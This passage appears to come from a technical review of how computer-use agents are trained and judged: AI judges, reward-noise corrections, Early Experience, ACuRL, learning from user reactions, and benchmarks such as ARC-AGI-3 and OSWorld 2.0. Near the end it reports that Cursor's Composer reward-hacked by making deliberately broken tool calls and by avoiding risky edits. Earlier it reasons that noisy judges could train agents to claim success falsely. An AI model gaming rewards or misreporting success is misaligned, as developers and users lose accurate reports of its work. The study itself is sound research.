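The corrected labels come from two people who reviewed the checkers' verdicts. They found no wrong passes but agreed that 34 of the roughly 160 failures should have been passes. In one of these, the agent had switched Chrome to Korean with a command instead of the settings page. Nearly ten points of VAGEN's apparent error therefore came from mistakes in OSWorld's checkers.

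Against the corrected labels, VAGEN's figures imply a false-positive rate of about 11% and a false-negative rate of about 5%. VAGEN did just as well on attempts by UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a much weaker agent (93.4% agreement), as on its own model's attempts, which suggests that it isn't especially prone to overlooking its own kinds of mistake.

Inspecting the computer adds many steps. VAGEN took 17.4 steps per verdict, compared with 28.5 for the attempt being judged. Without tools for inspecting the live computer, it took 6.4 steps, but its agreement with the checkers fell from 83.1% to 78.5%. The judge may also change something while inspecting the computer, so Cui and colleagues recommend running the judge in an isolated environment with limited permissions.

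They then used each judge as the source of rewards for training UI-TARS-1.5-7B with GRPO. The model made 16 attempts at each of 6,000 machine-written tasks. Its success rate on OSWorld rose from 22.4% to 34.3% with VAGEN's verdicts and to 30.5% with ProRe's. An agent can therefore improve substantially without a checker for any of its training tasks. But the training used the same kind of desktop as the test, so this result doesn't show that the agent improved in unfamiliar software.

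Another judge, ExeVRM, evaluates a video of the attempt. In the Do Not Disturb case, a video might have shown whether the switch moved before the panel closed, but it couldn't have shown whether the setting was still on a minute later. PRO-CUA scores single steps, which could keep GRPO from rewarding the wrong clicks in a successful attempt. Cui and colleagues consider scoring single steps a harder problem and leave it to future work.

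### VeriCUA: learning what to check and when to stop

VAGEN follows written instructions about when to look further. *VeriCUA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026; not the CUA-Gym team) instead trains a judge to make that decision. The judge writes three to five criteria and marks each as met, failed or uncertain. If it can't reach a verdict, it sends the uncertain criteria to a second model, the probe, which operates the software and returns evidence. The probe gets at most two rounds of 15 steps.

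A criterion that includes where to look can save the probe a lot of searching. One task was to turn off Presenter Console, a feature of the presentation program Impress. The trained judge's criterion included both the setting and the menu that contains it, and the probe found the setting in two steps. Another judge's criterion included only the setting, and the probe searched for nine steps and failed.

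Training uses OSWorld's checkers to determine whether the judge's verdict was right. The reward also depends on whether the judge used the probe:

| Verdict | Without the probe | With the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +1.0 | +0.7 |
| Incorrect | −0.7 | −0.3 |
| None, or unreadable | −1.0 | −1.0 |

These numbers determine how sure the judge should be before it stops. Let p be its chance of being right without the probe and q its chance with it. If it always reaches a verdict, then

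expected reward without the probe = p − 0.7(1 − p) = 1.7p − 0.7

expected reward with the probe = 0.7q − 0.3(1 − q) = q − 0.3

If the probe settles the question for certain, q is 1 and the second line gives 0.7. The probe is then worth using only when p is below 0.82. If the probe leaves a 10% chance of error, the threshold falls to about 0.76.

GRPO doesn't suit this training because it needs several attempts from the same starting point. The judge starts from whatever state the agent left the computer in, which may include an unsaved document or an open dialogue box, and repeating the agent's actions may not recreate that state. Wang and colleagues therefore compare each verdict's reward with rewards from other tasks in the same batch.

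The table shows the judges' agreement with the benchmarks' own checkers. Wang and colleagues trained the judges only on OSWorld, so MobileWorld, which tests phone tasks, and WebArena-Verified were new to the judges.

| Judge | OSWorld | MobileWorld | WebArena-Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, untrained | 81.9% | 64.0% | 58.5% |
| Kimi K2.6, untrained | 75.9% | 74.0% | 59.0% |
| Qwen3-VL 4B, before → after training | 73.7% → 82.0% | 73.5% → 77.5% | 61.5% → 62.8% |
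| Qwen3-VL 2B, before → after training | 66.5% → 77.8% | 65.0% → 72.5% | 55.0% → 62.0% |
| MiniCPM-V 1B, before → after training | 52.3% → 77.1% | 58.8% → 75.5% | 40.5% → 62.3% |

Judging carried over to new platforms better than acting did for Xi and colleagues' small agents. The 4B judge gained about a third as much on the two new platforms as on OSWorld, and the 2B judge gained nearly two thirds as much. The agents gained less than a tenth as much in new environments as in the one where they trained. A likely reason for the difference is that judges do similar work on every platform, working out what would prove success and recognising when the evidence is sufficient.

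Part of the transfer is easier than it looks, though. The judge didn't have to operate a phone, because Wang and colleagues paired it with a different probe that already could. The smallest model probably also learned to give clear verdicts in the required format, since it scored 40.5% before training, which is worse than guessing between pass and fail. The 4B judge's gain of 1.25 points on WebArena-Verified is five verdicts out of 400.

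Wang and colleagues' small judge is practically level with GPT-5.4 on OSWorld, and the lead they stress comes from the other platforms. Its clearer advantage is that the probe used 48% to 60% fewer tokens with it than with GPT-5.4, which had been given worked examples.

Training with rewards from VeriCUA improved an agent modestly. Wang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter agent on 206 OSWorld tasks that use one program each, then gave it four tries at each of those tasks and at each of 74 new ones that use several programs. The share of all 280 tasks solved at least once rose from 43.9% to 47.1%. The number of new tasks solved rose from 13 (17.6%) to 17 (23.0%). An agent trained with rewards from the untrained version of the same judge solved 15 of the new tasks.

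During this training the judge used the probe in only 4.3% of cases, so nearly all its verdicts came from screenshots. It disagreed with OSWorld's checkers 18.6% of the time, and its false-negative rate was 4.6%, so most disagreements must have been attempts that the judge passed and the checker failed. Some of those were probably checker errors, but in the rest the judge rewarded the agent for a failed attempt.

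Training VeriCUA's judge also required checkers, on 280 OSWorld tasks. With this approach, fewer domains need hand-written checkers, but at least one still does. The judge may also learn the checkers' mistakes, because training rewards it for matching their results.

### Learning from a judge that makes mistakes

Even the best of these judges is sometimes wrong. Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, measure how often a judge errs and adjust the rewards to compensate. Let a be the false-positive rate and b the false-negative rate. On average, a failed attempt then receives a reward of a instead of 0, and a successful one receives 1 − b instead of 1. This formula restores the correct averages:

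corrected reward = (observed reward − a) / (1 − a − b)

If a is 0.1 and b is 0.2, the denominator is 0.7. A pass becomes 0.9/0.7 = 1.29, and a fail becomes −0.1/0.7 = −0.14. The judge passes 80% of successful attempts, so their average reward is

0.8 × 1.29 + 0.2 × (−0.14) = 1

Failed attempts pass 10% of the time, and their average is

0.1 × 1.29 + 0.9 × (−0.14) = 0

The correction is right on average but not in any single case. A failed attempt that the judge wrongly passes now gets 1.29 instead of 1.

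Sumyk and Kosovan tested this on three operating systems with UI-TARS as the agent and a 7-billion-parameter judge that sees only the final screenshot. They wrote 7,560 tasks and set aside a third, which humans labelled, to measure a and b for each system. They trained with PPO instead of GRPO. The table gives success rates on separate benchmarks.

| Training | macOSWorld | Windows Agent Arena | OSWorld (Linux) |
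|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4% | 33.1% | 28.3% |
| One agent for all systems, raw verdicts | 12.9% | 38.3% | 38.5% |
| One agent for all systems, corrected rewards | 14.4% | 40.3% | 39.9% |
| One agent per system, raw verdicts | 14.9% | 35.7% | 41.8% |
| One agent per system, corrected rewards | 20.3% | 44.2% | 43.2% |

Even this simple judge's raw verdicts helped on every benchmark. The correction added an average of 5.1 points for the separate agents and 1.6 for the shared one.

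In theory, the pattern should be the opposite. When one agent trains on one system, the correction subtracts a constant from every reward and divides the result by a constant. Sumyk and Kosovan acknowledge that such a change shouldn't affect methods of this kind on average, though in practice it can affect how stable training is. The correction should matter more for the shared agent, because the rates differ between systems. Sumyk and Kosovan report one success rate per condition, so some of the 5.1 points may be chance.

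With GRPO, the correction cancels exactly. Correcting every reward in a group turns the mean into (mean − a)/(1 − a − b) and divides the standard deviation by 1 − a − b, so

corrected advantage = [(r − a) − (mean − a)] / standard deviation = (r − mean) / standard deviation

The correction leaves the original advantage unchanged. In a group of eight attempts with two passes, each pass gets +1.73 and each fail −0.58, with or without the correction. *SetGRPO* (2026) confirms experimentally that shifting all the rewards in a group, or multiplying them by a positive number, has no systematic effect on training. *Self-Evolving Spatial Reasoning in Vision Language Models via Geometric Logic Consistency* (2026) proves a similar result and notes that it is not guaranteed for other changes to the rewards.

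The cancellation doesn't make the errors harmless. When half the attempts succeed, a perfect checker gives successes an advantage of +1 and failures −1, a gap of 2. With a at 0.1 and b at 0.2, the average gap shrinks to 1.4. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive the general rule:

average gap = (1 − a − b) / standard deviation of the observed rewards

If a and b add up to less than 1, the agent still learns, but more slowly. If they add up to more than 1, good attempts get lower rewards than bad ones on average, and the agent gets worse. Rad and colleagues found the same turning point when they added artificial errors to the rewards of a 3-billion-parameter model learning to write Python.

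In Rad and colleagues' basic model, an agent with an imperfect judge eventually becomes as good as one with a perfect checker. But El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) prove in *Noise-corrected GRPO* that a judge's errors also lower the final success rate. Their analysis includes GRPO's penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model, which the basic model leaves out. Errors weaken the training signal, so it can't move the agent as far against that penalty. El Mansouri and colleagues' correction, applied to GRPO's update, raised accuracy by up to 6.7 points on mathematics and 1.5 on code.

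False positives are most harmful on hard tasks. The next table applies the error rates from Microsoft's 140 attempts to an agent that succeeds 50% or 2% of the time, assuming the error rates stay the same.

| Judge | 1 − a − b | Passes that are real, agent succeeds 50% of the time | Passes that are real, agent succeeds 2% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 0.31 | 63% | 3% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 0.45 | 75% | 6% |
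| Universal Verifier | 0.67 | 99% | 58% |

At a 2% success rate, 98 of every 100 attempts fail, so a judge with even a modest false-positive rate wrongly passes more attempts than the agent completes successfully. If a developer fine-tuned an agent on the attempts that WebJudge passed, about 94% of the examples would be failures. The Universal Verifier misses a third of the successes, but most of the attempts it passes did succeed.

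All these calculations assume that the judge's errors are random, with one fixed rate for failed attempts and one for successful attempts. Real judges' error rates probably vary within each group. Suppose a judge passes 5% of failed attempts that end with an honest report, 60% of those that end with a confident claim of success, and 50% of successful attempts whose result isn't visible on the screen. GRPO would then train the agent to claim success, and would favour a failed attempt with a confident claim over a successful one whose result isn't visible. No correction based on the judge's average error rates would change that ranking.

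Some evidence suggests that an agent's own words affect the judge's verdict. On attempts by the weaker agent, UI-TARS, Cui and colleagues found that a judge given only screenshots agreed with the corrected labels 86.7% of the time, compared with 85.3% for a judge also given the agent's text and actions. The difference is only about five attempts, but the researchers attribute it to the many false statements in UI-TARS's text. The same extra information helped slightly on Claude's attempts.

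The judge's error rates can also change as the agent improves and reaches screens that were rare when the developers measured the judge. Sumyk and Kosovan warn that their correction may then be wrong, and they suggest measuring the rates separately for each application or type of task. People would have to label attempts in each new application, though only a sample of them.

### How accuracy varies between platforms

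A judge's accuracy on one platform does not reliably predict its accuracy on another. VeriCUA's 4B judge agreed with the checkers on 82.0% of desktop attempts, 77.5% of phone attempts and 62.8% of web attempts. GPT-5.4's accuracy was 18 points lower on phone than on desktop, while Kimi K2.6's was only two points lower. OSReward addresses this variation by testing judges across platforms.

Some of the variation comes from errors in the labels. VAGEN agreed with the checkers on 93.1% of phone attempts and 83.1% of desktop attempts. After people corrected the desktop labels, its agreement there was 92.9%, so most of the gap came from errors in OSWorld's checkers. Wang and colleagues used checkers as the standard on all three platforms, and checker errors may explain part of the low web scores.

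The tasks also differ. The Universal Verifier agreed with people on 79% to 88% of the Browserbase attempts, which were also on the web but came from another benchmark and a single agent. A developer would therefore have to test a judge on the software where the agent will learn. For example, GPT-5.4 looked as good as VeriCUA's trained judge on desktop tasks, but on phones it was less accurate than the 4-billion-parameter model underlying that judge, even without any training.

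## Learning in a new application with no human-written check: Early Experience and ACuRL

An agent in unfamiliar software gets some information from how the software responds to its actions, even without a checker or a judge. For example, entering an impossible date on a booking form produces an error message, and clicking the wrong button opens the wrong page. In *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained agents on such responses without any reward.

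Early Experience starts from demonstrations, which are records of an expert completing tasks. Ordinary imitation learning trains a model to repeat the expert's action in each state, so the model gets no data on what other actions would have done. Early Experience has the agent try several alternatives at each step and records what happens. In ALFWorld, a simulated household, trying eight alternatives at each of 21,031 steps produced 189,279 examples, including the expert's actions.

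Zhang and colleagues used these examples in two ways. In next-state prediction, which they call implicit world modelling, the model learns to predict what the environment will return after a given action. In one customer-service example, the agent tried to look up a customer with a tool called "find_user_id_by_name_and_zip". The real tool's name has no "and" before "zip", so the system returned "Unknown action". Learning to predict that response can teach the model that the tool doesn't exist. After this prediction training, the model trains on the demonstrations as usual.

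In self-reflection, the model sees the expert's action, the alternatives and their results, and explains why the expert's choice was better. For example, if an expert shopper clicks on a $15 blue shirt and the agent tries a $30 red one, the model explains that the red shirt exceeds the customer's $20 budget. The model then learns to write the explanation followed by the expert's action.

Reflexion needs a signal that an attempt failed, but the Early Experience prompt already identifies the expert's action. The model therefore has to generate a justification for that action even if it can't work out why the expert chose it. For the WebArena websites, Zhang and colleagues discarded explanations that favoured a different action, which left 3,190 examples from 7,044 demonstrated steps.

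### Gains over imitation

Both methods beat imitation alone in all 24 combinations of three models and eight environments, with the same number of training steps. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B. SearchQA's scores measure overlap with the reference answer, and the other scores are success rates.

| Environment | Untrained | Imitation | With next-state prediction | With self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
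| ALFWorld (household) | 25.0 | 80.5 | 85.9 | 85.2 |
| ScienceWorld (laboratory) | 3.1 | 54.7 | 57.0 | 68.0 |
| TravelPlanner (itineraries) | 0.0 | 17.2 | 25.0 | 32.2 |
| BFCLv3 (software tools) | 6.7 | 16.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Tau-Bench (customer service) | 6.0 | 35.9 | 40.8 | 41.7 |
| SearchQA (questions) | 21.0 | 41.0 | 44.3 | 41.8 |
| WebShop (shopping) | 0.0 | 47.3 | 58.6 | 58.2 |
| WebArena-Lite (websites) | 0.6 | 4.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

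Most of the improvement came from the demonstrations. On average, imitation raised the score by 29 points, and Early Experience added another five to seven points. The WebArena gain was six of 165 tasks.

Seeing the results of the alternatives seems to matter for self-reflection. When the model explained the expert's actions without seeing any alternatives or their results, its WebShop score fell from 47.3% to 25.0%.

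The tests that Zhang and colleagues call out-of-domain use altered versions of the same benchmarks. On the altered ALFWorld, the 8B model scored 63.3% after imitation, 78.1% with next-state prediction and 72.7% with self-reflection. The gains on new sets of search questions were two to three points.

Training lowered the success rate in one of these tests, where the agent had to recognise that none of its tools could do what the user asked. The untrained model succeeded 8.0% of the time, compared with 1.3% after imitation, 4.0% with next-state prediction and 0% with self-reflection. The demonstrations covered only requests that the available tools could fulfil, so the agent may have learned to call a tool even when none was suitable. None of the tests measured how an agent trained in one of the eight environments performed in another.

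### Reinforcement learning afterwards

Zhang and colleagues then trained the agents with GRPO in three environments that had rewards. The table shows Llama 3.1 8B's success rates before and after GRPO in two of them.

| Starting point | WebShop | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.0% → 0.8% | 25.0% → 83.6% |
| Imitation | 47.3% → 80.5% | 80.5% → 93.8% |
| Next-state prediction | 58.6% → 91.4% | 85.9% → 97.7% |
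| Self-reflection | 58.2% → 89.8% | 85.2% → 98.5% |

The untrained model learned almost nothing in WebShop, as expected when nearly every group of attempts fails. Starting from either imitation or Early Experience gave GRPO successes to learn from, but the agents that started from Early Experience finished about ten points higher than those that started from imitation.

The advantage was less consistent in SearchQA. Zhang and colleagues report that it never reversed, which is true of the average over four question sets. But on MuSiQue, the source of the training questions, the agent that started from imitation finished ahead in three of six comparisons.

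### What Early Experience still needs

The demonstrations contain information about success, often because a checker was used to select them. For Tau-Bench, a Llama model attempted each training task four times, and Zhang and colleagues kept only attempts with full reward, which covered 452 of 495 tasks. For SearchQA they kept attempts whose answer matched the reference, and for WebArena they took successful runs by other agents. The method uses no reward once it has the demonstrations, but those three sets would have been much harder to collect without a reward.

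People can also supply demonstrations, as they did for WebShop, and the agent may not need many. Early Experience needed only an eighth of the 1,571 WebShop demonstrations, or about 200, to beat imitation trained on the full set. In ALFWorld, it needed half of the demonstrations to do the same. TravelPlanner had only 45 demonstrations.

Like GRPO, Early Experience usually needs a resettable copy of the software, because the agent tries several actions from the same state. In WebShop, one alternative is to click "Buy Now", which a live shop would treat as a real order.

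### Whether accurate predictions cause the gains

Next-state prediction seems likely to help an agent by teaching it how its environment works. Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation on later methods in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*. In their main experiments, GRPO rewarded Qwen2.5 7B when its prediction resembled the real next observation. For comparison, they trained one model to predict observations from unrelated moments and rewarded another at random. They tested the agents in ALFWorld with and without a list of permitted actions.

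| Training | Correct predictions | Success with action list | Success without list |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 11.5% | 0.02% |
| Real next observation | 57.0% | 37.3% | 9.0% |
| Unrelated observation | 27.3% | 34.6% | 14.5% |
| Random reward | 52.8% | 30.4% | 14.3% |

Training agents to predict unrelated observations made their predictions much worse but kept most of the gain when they had the action list. Without the list, it worked better than training them to predict the real observations. All the trained agents produced fewer invalid actions and repeated themselves less. With the list, the share of steps spent in loops fell from 25% to 2–6%.

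This doesn't refute Early Experience, which uses supervised training and compares its agents with agents that had already learned from demonstrations. The comparison agents had probably acquired some of the same habits. But Zhang and colleagues didn't try unrelated next states, so their experiments can't show how much of the extra gain comes from knowing the environment.

### ACuRL: practice without demonstrations

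Xue, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Continual Learning of Computer-Use Agents for Environment Adaptation*, dispense with demonstrations as well. Their method, ACuRL, starts with an application and a collection of ordinary documents from the web:

1. The agent explores the application freely, then opens the documents and looks through them.
2. GPT-5 reads the records of this exploration and writes an initial set of tasks. The agent attempts them so that the program can estimate their difficulty.
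3. GPT-5 writes 256 new tasks to suit the agent. It makes mastered tasks harder, puts partly mastered ones in new situations, and divides those that are too difficult into smaller ones.
4. The agent practises with GRPO, and a judge model scores every attempt.
5. The program measures the agent's success on each task, and steps 3 and 4 repeat for three rounds in total.

People reviewed 144 of the tasks and found 94% of them meaningful and possible. Adjusting the difficulty also helped. With this adjustment, the agent's score in the presentation program Impress rose from 31.1% to 40.7% over three rounds. It reached 36.4% when GPT-5 wrote new tasks without considering the agent's earlier results, and 32.6% when the agent kept practising the first set of tasks.

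The reward comes from CUAJudge, which runs on GPT-5 mini. It compares the computer's state before and after the attempt, and has to cite screenshots and actions as evidence for each requirement. Its verdicts matched human judgments on 93.7% of 288 attempts from training, and matched those of OSWorld's checkers on 87.5% of 1,444 attempts by other agents.

On attempts by OpenAI's o3, however, only 42.1% of those CUAJudge passed were successes according to the checkers. The published rates imply that o3 succeeded about 9% of the time, so even a few wrong passes outnumbered the correct ones. In the training sample, where the agent succeeded in roughly half of its attempts, 94.5% of passes were correct. ACuRL probably also makes its judge's passes more reliable by keeping tasks within the agent's ability.

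Xue and colleagues trained a separate copy of UI-TARS-1.5-7B in each of six applications and scored the copies with the benchmarks' own checkers. KAlgebra (mathematics) and Celestia (astronomy) were probably unfamiliar to the model. The last column shows each copy's average change in score across the five applications in which it did not practise.

| Practised in | Success there, before → after | Gain | Average change elsewhere |
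|---|---|---|---|
| Impress (slides) | 31.1% → 40.7% | +9.6 | +3.1 |
| Calc (spreadsheets) | 6.5% → 9.0% | +2.5 | +1.3 |
| Writer (documents) | 10.8% → 15.6% | +4.8 | +3.2 |
| Thunderbird (email) | 35.5% → 57.8% | +22.3 | +2.4 |
| KAlgebra | 10.8% → 28.0% | +17.2 | +2.0 |
| Celestia | 17.2% → 24.2% | +7.0 | +5.2 |
| Average | | +10.6 | +2.9 |

The agents kept just over a quarter of their gain when they moved to another application, compared with less than a tenth in Xi and colleagues' text environments. But half of the gain in other applications came from Thunderbird, where the test has only 15 tasks. Without Thunderbird, scores in applications the agents hadn't practised in rose by an average of 1.7 points. Scores fell in 7 of the 30 pairs of practice and test applications, including a drop from 17.2% to 14.2% in Celestia after practice in KAlgebra.

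Training in several applications produced a less specialised agent. After practising in Impress, then KAlgebra, then Calc, it averaged 24.7% across all six applications, up from 18.7%. Its Calc score was 6.6%, almost the same as before training, and its KAlgebra score was 16.1%, far below the KAlgebra specialist's 28.0%. Yet it scored 24.2% in Celestia, where it had never practised, matching the score of the agent trained there. Xue and colleagues suggest that habits such as exploring menus and avoiding redundant actions carried over.

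### Learning from ordinary use

Once people start using an agent, it can also learn from their reactions. A user may correct a mistake, repeat a request or undo a change. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains the model on these reactions while people continue to use it.

A judge model evaluates each response using what came next, such as a user's reply, a tool's output or an error message. It scores the response several times as good (+1), bad (−1) or unclear (0), and the most common score becomes the reward. If what came next also contains advice, such as "you should have checked the file first", the judge condenses it into a hint. The program adds the hint to the original prompt and measures how it changes the probability of each word in the model's response. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the words that the hint favoured, even when the hint is absent.

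Wang and colleagues tested this with three simulated users. A student wanted homework that didn't look AI-written, a teaching assistant wanted detailed grading, and a teacher wanted friendly comments. The researchers counted how many sessions it took for the agent's first reply to meet the user's preference three times in a row.

| Method | Sessions, one agent for all three users | Sessions, one agent per user |
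|---|---|---|
| Votes and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Votes only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0, which stores notes without training | 14.5 | 15.1 |

Combining votes and hints worked best, though with separate agents it was no faster than storing notes. The preferences concern tone, length and formatting, which are much easier to learn than how a new application works. In a computer-use test, judging each step raised the score only from 0.31 to 0.33. That experiment also used ordinary success rewards and tested the agent on its training tasks.

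There is also evidence from real users, mostly outside multi-step agent work. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) used the user's next message, without a judge, to reassess each word of a reply. Training on 14,000 real conversations raised Qwen3 8B's score on an instruction-following test from 83.9% to 85.0%. At Tencent Cloud, *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) trained a code-completion model on the code that users left in place after editing its suggestions, so each edit in effect gave the model a new expert demonstration. The share of suggestions that users accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%.

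The code-editor company Cursor trains its coding agent, Composer, on users' reactions and can release a new version every five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports 2.28% more edits that lasted and 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies in a test with users.

Training on these reactions also produced reward hacking. Cursor initially discarded attempts with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to avoid a penalty by making a broken call on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalised for code it didn't write. Cursor changed the rewards to stop both behaviours.

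### What a new application can supply

The firm with its own booking system and 30 employees could use any of these methods, though some would be harder than others. Its employees could record demonstrations, and the TravelPlanner results suggest that a few dozen might help. The firm would still need a test copy of the system, where an agent could make mistakes without cancelling real bookings.

A judge is available immediately, and ACuRL's gains in KAlgebra suggest such a judge can work in specialised software. But a general model may not know that a booking counts only after a manager approves it, so someone at the firm would have to check a sample of the judge's verdicts.

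User reactions become available only after the agent is in use, and 30 people produce few of them, whereas Cursor collects billions of tokens of interaction for each update. Users also react only to what they notice, so an agent could keep entering the wrong tax code until an accountant complains. The experiments in *Learning on the Job* (2026) avoid this uncertainty by using feedback that a real office can't count on. The benchmark's evaluator gives the agent either a correct verdict or, after a failure, the right sequence of actions.

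The methods apply widely, but the agents they produce improve mostly in the environment where they trained. Zhang and colleagues trained separately for each environment, and most of ACuRL's gain was in the target application. Cursor plans to use its method to adapt Composer to particular organisations. An agent that works well in one system may be enough for the booking firm.

The broadest evidence for a more general agent comes from *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026). After training to predict what environments return, its model gained 9.0 to 11.3 points on three benchmarks from domains absent from that training. The paper attributes this to a habit of predicting an action's result before taking it. Che and colleagues' experiment suggests that the training may instead have mainly made the agent less repetitive and better at producing valid actions. Those habits could also carry over to new software,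 but they wouldn't help an agent determine whether a booking still needs a manager's approval.

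## Frontier models on unfamiliar tasks: what skills and what bad habits carry over

The booking firm could instead use a frontier model (one of the most capable models available) without training it further. Such a model has already been trained on a very large number of checkable tasks, and some of that training may help with unfamiliar software.

Outsiders know only the outline of this training, partly from reports of what labs spend on environments. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) adds that, during training, its models write private reasoning before each reply or tool call, keep that reasoning in the conversation history, and continue from a summary when the history gets too long.

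The labs don't publish the full mixture of tasks they train on. Xi and colleagues could call a score held-out because they had chosen the training environments for their small models themselves, but nobody outside OpenAI can do the same for GPT-6. Outsiders can only test a model on tasks that its training is unlikely to have included, and they can be less sure that it excluded them once a benchmark has been public for a few months.

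### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small two-dimensional games that come without instructions. The agent receives each frame as text, along with the level it has reached and the actions it can take. It has to work out what the actions do, what counts as winning and how to win. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested the games on people first. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that each person had a single attempt at a game and the same information the AI would get, and that every game was beaten by at least two people.

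The score depends on how far the agent gets and how efficiently it plays compared with people. ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, but this means only that each game was solved by at least one person. OpenAI estimates from the published logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

When ARC Prize launched the benchmark in March 2026, frontier models scored under 1%. The table gives the results for OpenAI's models on the games ARC Prize reserves for testing.

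| Model | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |

The GPT-6 figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes ARC Prize's results for GPT-6.2 in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) also reports that GPT-6.2 was the first model to reach 100%.

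The two set-ups use the same games but retain different information from earlier actions. The standard one is minimal so that ARC Prize can compare models from different companies on equal terms. As OpenAI described it in July, the program discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and kept only the past moves and brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, it also dropped the oldest messages. The adapted set-up keeps the private reasoning between actions and uses compaction, the company's own method of summarising a long history.

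Memory made a large difference. With both settings on, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. For GPT-6 Astra, memory mattered more than how long it reasoned about each move. At the low reasoning setting, its score rose from 17.5% in the standard set-up to 98.0% in the adapted one.

OpenAI's models train and work with retained reasoning, which the standard set-up takes away. GPT-6 Astra could handle unfamiliar games but did much worse with an unfamiliar kind of memory. Xi and colleagues thought their small agent had similarly come to depend on a list of permitted actions. But unfamiliarity is only part of the explanation for GPT-6 Astra's worse results, because even a well-practised person would play badly if they forgot every plan after each move.

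ARC Prize's records of the games suggest that GPT-6 Astra invented a compact notation for each game to record where objects were, what each control did, and which changes to make in which order. In the adapted set-up, it used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected AI to need far more exploration than people, even when it won.

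In a separate test, the model could also write and run code. In one game, a maze with guards and moving patrols, it started with a program for finding routes, then added programs for combat, for predicting the patrols, and for comparing its predictions with what happened. People had no such tools, so this test doesn't allow a comparison with human players, but it shows the model building an account of a new environment and correcting it, a skill that could be useful in almost any software.

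How much this reveals about transfer depends on what OpenAI trained the model on. Each game is new, but all the games share a format, and 25 of them are public. They also behave the same way every time and have definite goals, so a lab could write thousands of similar games, add programs that check for success, and let agents practise on them. The scores don't show whether OpenAI did this. The agent also gets a success signal while it plays, because the level number goes up when it succeeds. ARC-AGI-3 therefore tests agents in new environments, but it provides little evidence about tasks that have no such signal.

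OpenAI cites a demonstration in which Ethan Mollick had GPT-5.6 Sol play *Slay the Spire 2*, a game that wasn't designed as a benchmark. The model beat a randomised daily challenge. The game came out after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data ends, so the model can't have practised on it, although it may well have read about the original *Slay the Spire*. This single demonstration shows that the model can win, but not how often.

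### Computer tasks that take more than an hour

OSWorld 2.0, also from XLANG Lab, is a separate benchmark from OSWorld and much harder. According to Epoch AI, it has 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, roughly 50 times as long as the original tasks. The tasks have about 27 checkpoints on average, some worth more than others. An agent completes a task in full only if it passes every checkpoint. The partial score is the average share of checkpoints it passes.

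In June 2026, the best agent was Claude Opus 4.8, with a limit of 500 steps. It completed 20.6% of the tasks in full and had a partial score of 54.8%. GPT-5.5 completed about 13%. Since a completed task has a partial score of 100%, the average for the tasks that Opus 4.8 didn't complete was

(54.8 − 20.6) / (100 − 20.6) = 0.43

It passed 43% of the checkpoints even on the tasks it failed, and only a minority of its mistakes were in clicking or coding. The agents in this test lost track of requirements, missed information that arrived partway through, guessed when they should have asked the user, and didn't check their work.

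Such lapses do more damage because the tasks are long. Suppose a task consists of 50 equally difficult stretches of about two minutes, and one uncorrected mistake ruins the whole task. To complete 20.6% of tasks, an agent would have to get each stretch right about 97% of the time (0.97^50 ≈ 0.22). GPT-5.4, an older model, scored 75.0% on the two-minute tasks of OSWorld-Verified, and an agent with that success rate on each stretch would almost never finish a long task. Remembering the instructions and noticing errors therefore help much more on OSWorld 2.0 than knowing where a program keeps its settings, and they are also the habits most likely to be useful in a new program.

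Newer models have much higher reported scores. OpenAI reports 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, at roughly 40 minutes per task, and 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, at roughly 75 minutes. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1* cites OpenAI's figure of 70.2% for Claude Opus 5. These are probably partial scores, the more lenient measure, because they follow far more smoothly from 54.8% than from 20.6%.

If so, they don't show how many tasks the agents finish. Suppose GPT-6 Astra passes 43% of the checkpoints on the tasks it fails, as Opus 4.8 did. A partial score of 72.6% would then mean it completes 52% of tasks in full. If it passes 65% of the checkpoints on failed tasks, the same score would mean it completes only 22%. This difference would matter a lot to a user who needs the whole job done.

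Scores from different dates may also not be directly comparable. Epoch AI records each run's reasoning setting, tools and step limit because these can differ between entries. The roughly 2,900 checkpoints could also contain mistakes, and the original OSWorld needed extensive repairs. When the maintainers fix mistakes, scores can change even if the agents don't.

### Office work judged by the people who do it

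Epoch AI has tested models on its own work, judging them by the standards it uses for employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports results from October on five categories of task that staff do regularly, including graphic design and planning research projects. The model has to gather the context it needs and use the right tools. Epoch then scores the result on a rubric, where 100% means it would be fine to hand the task over to AI.

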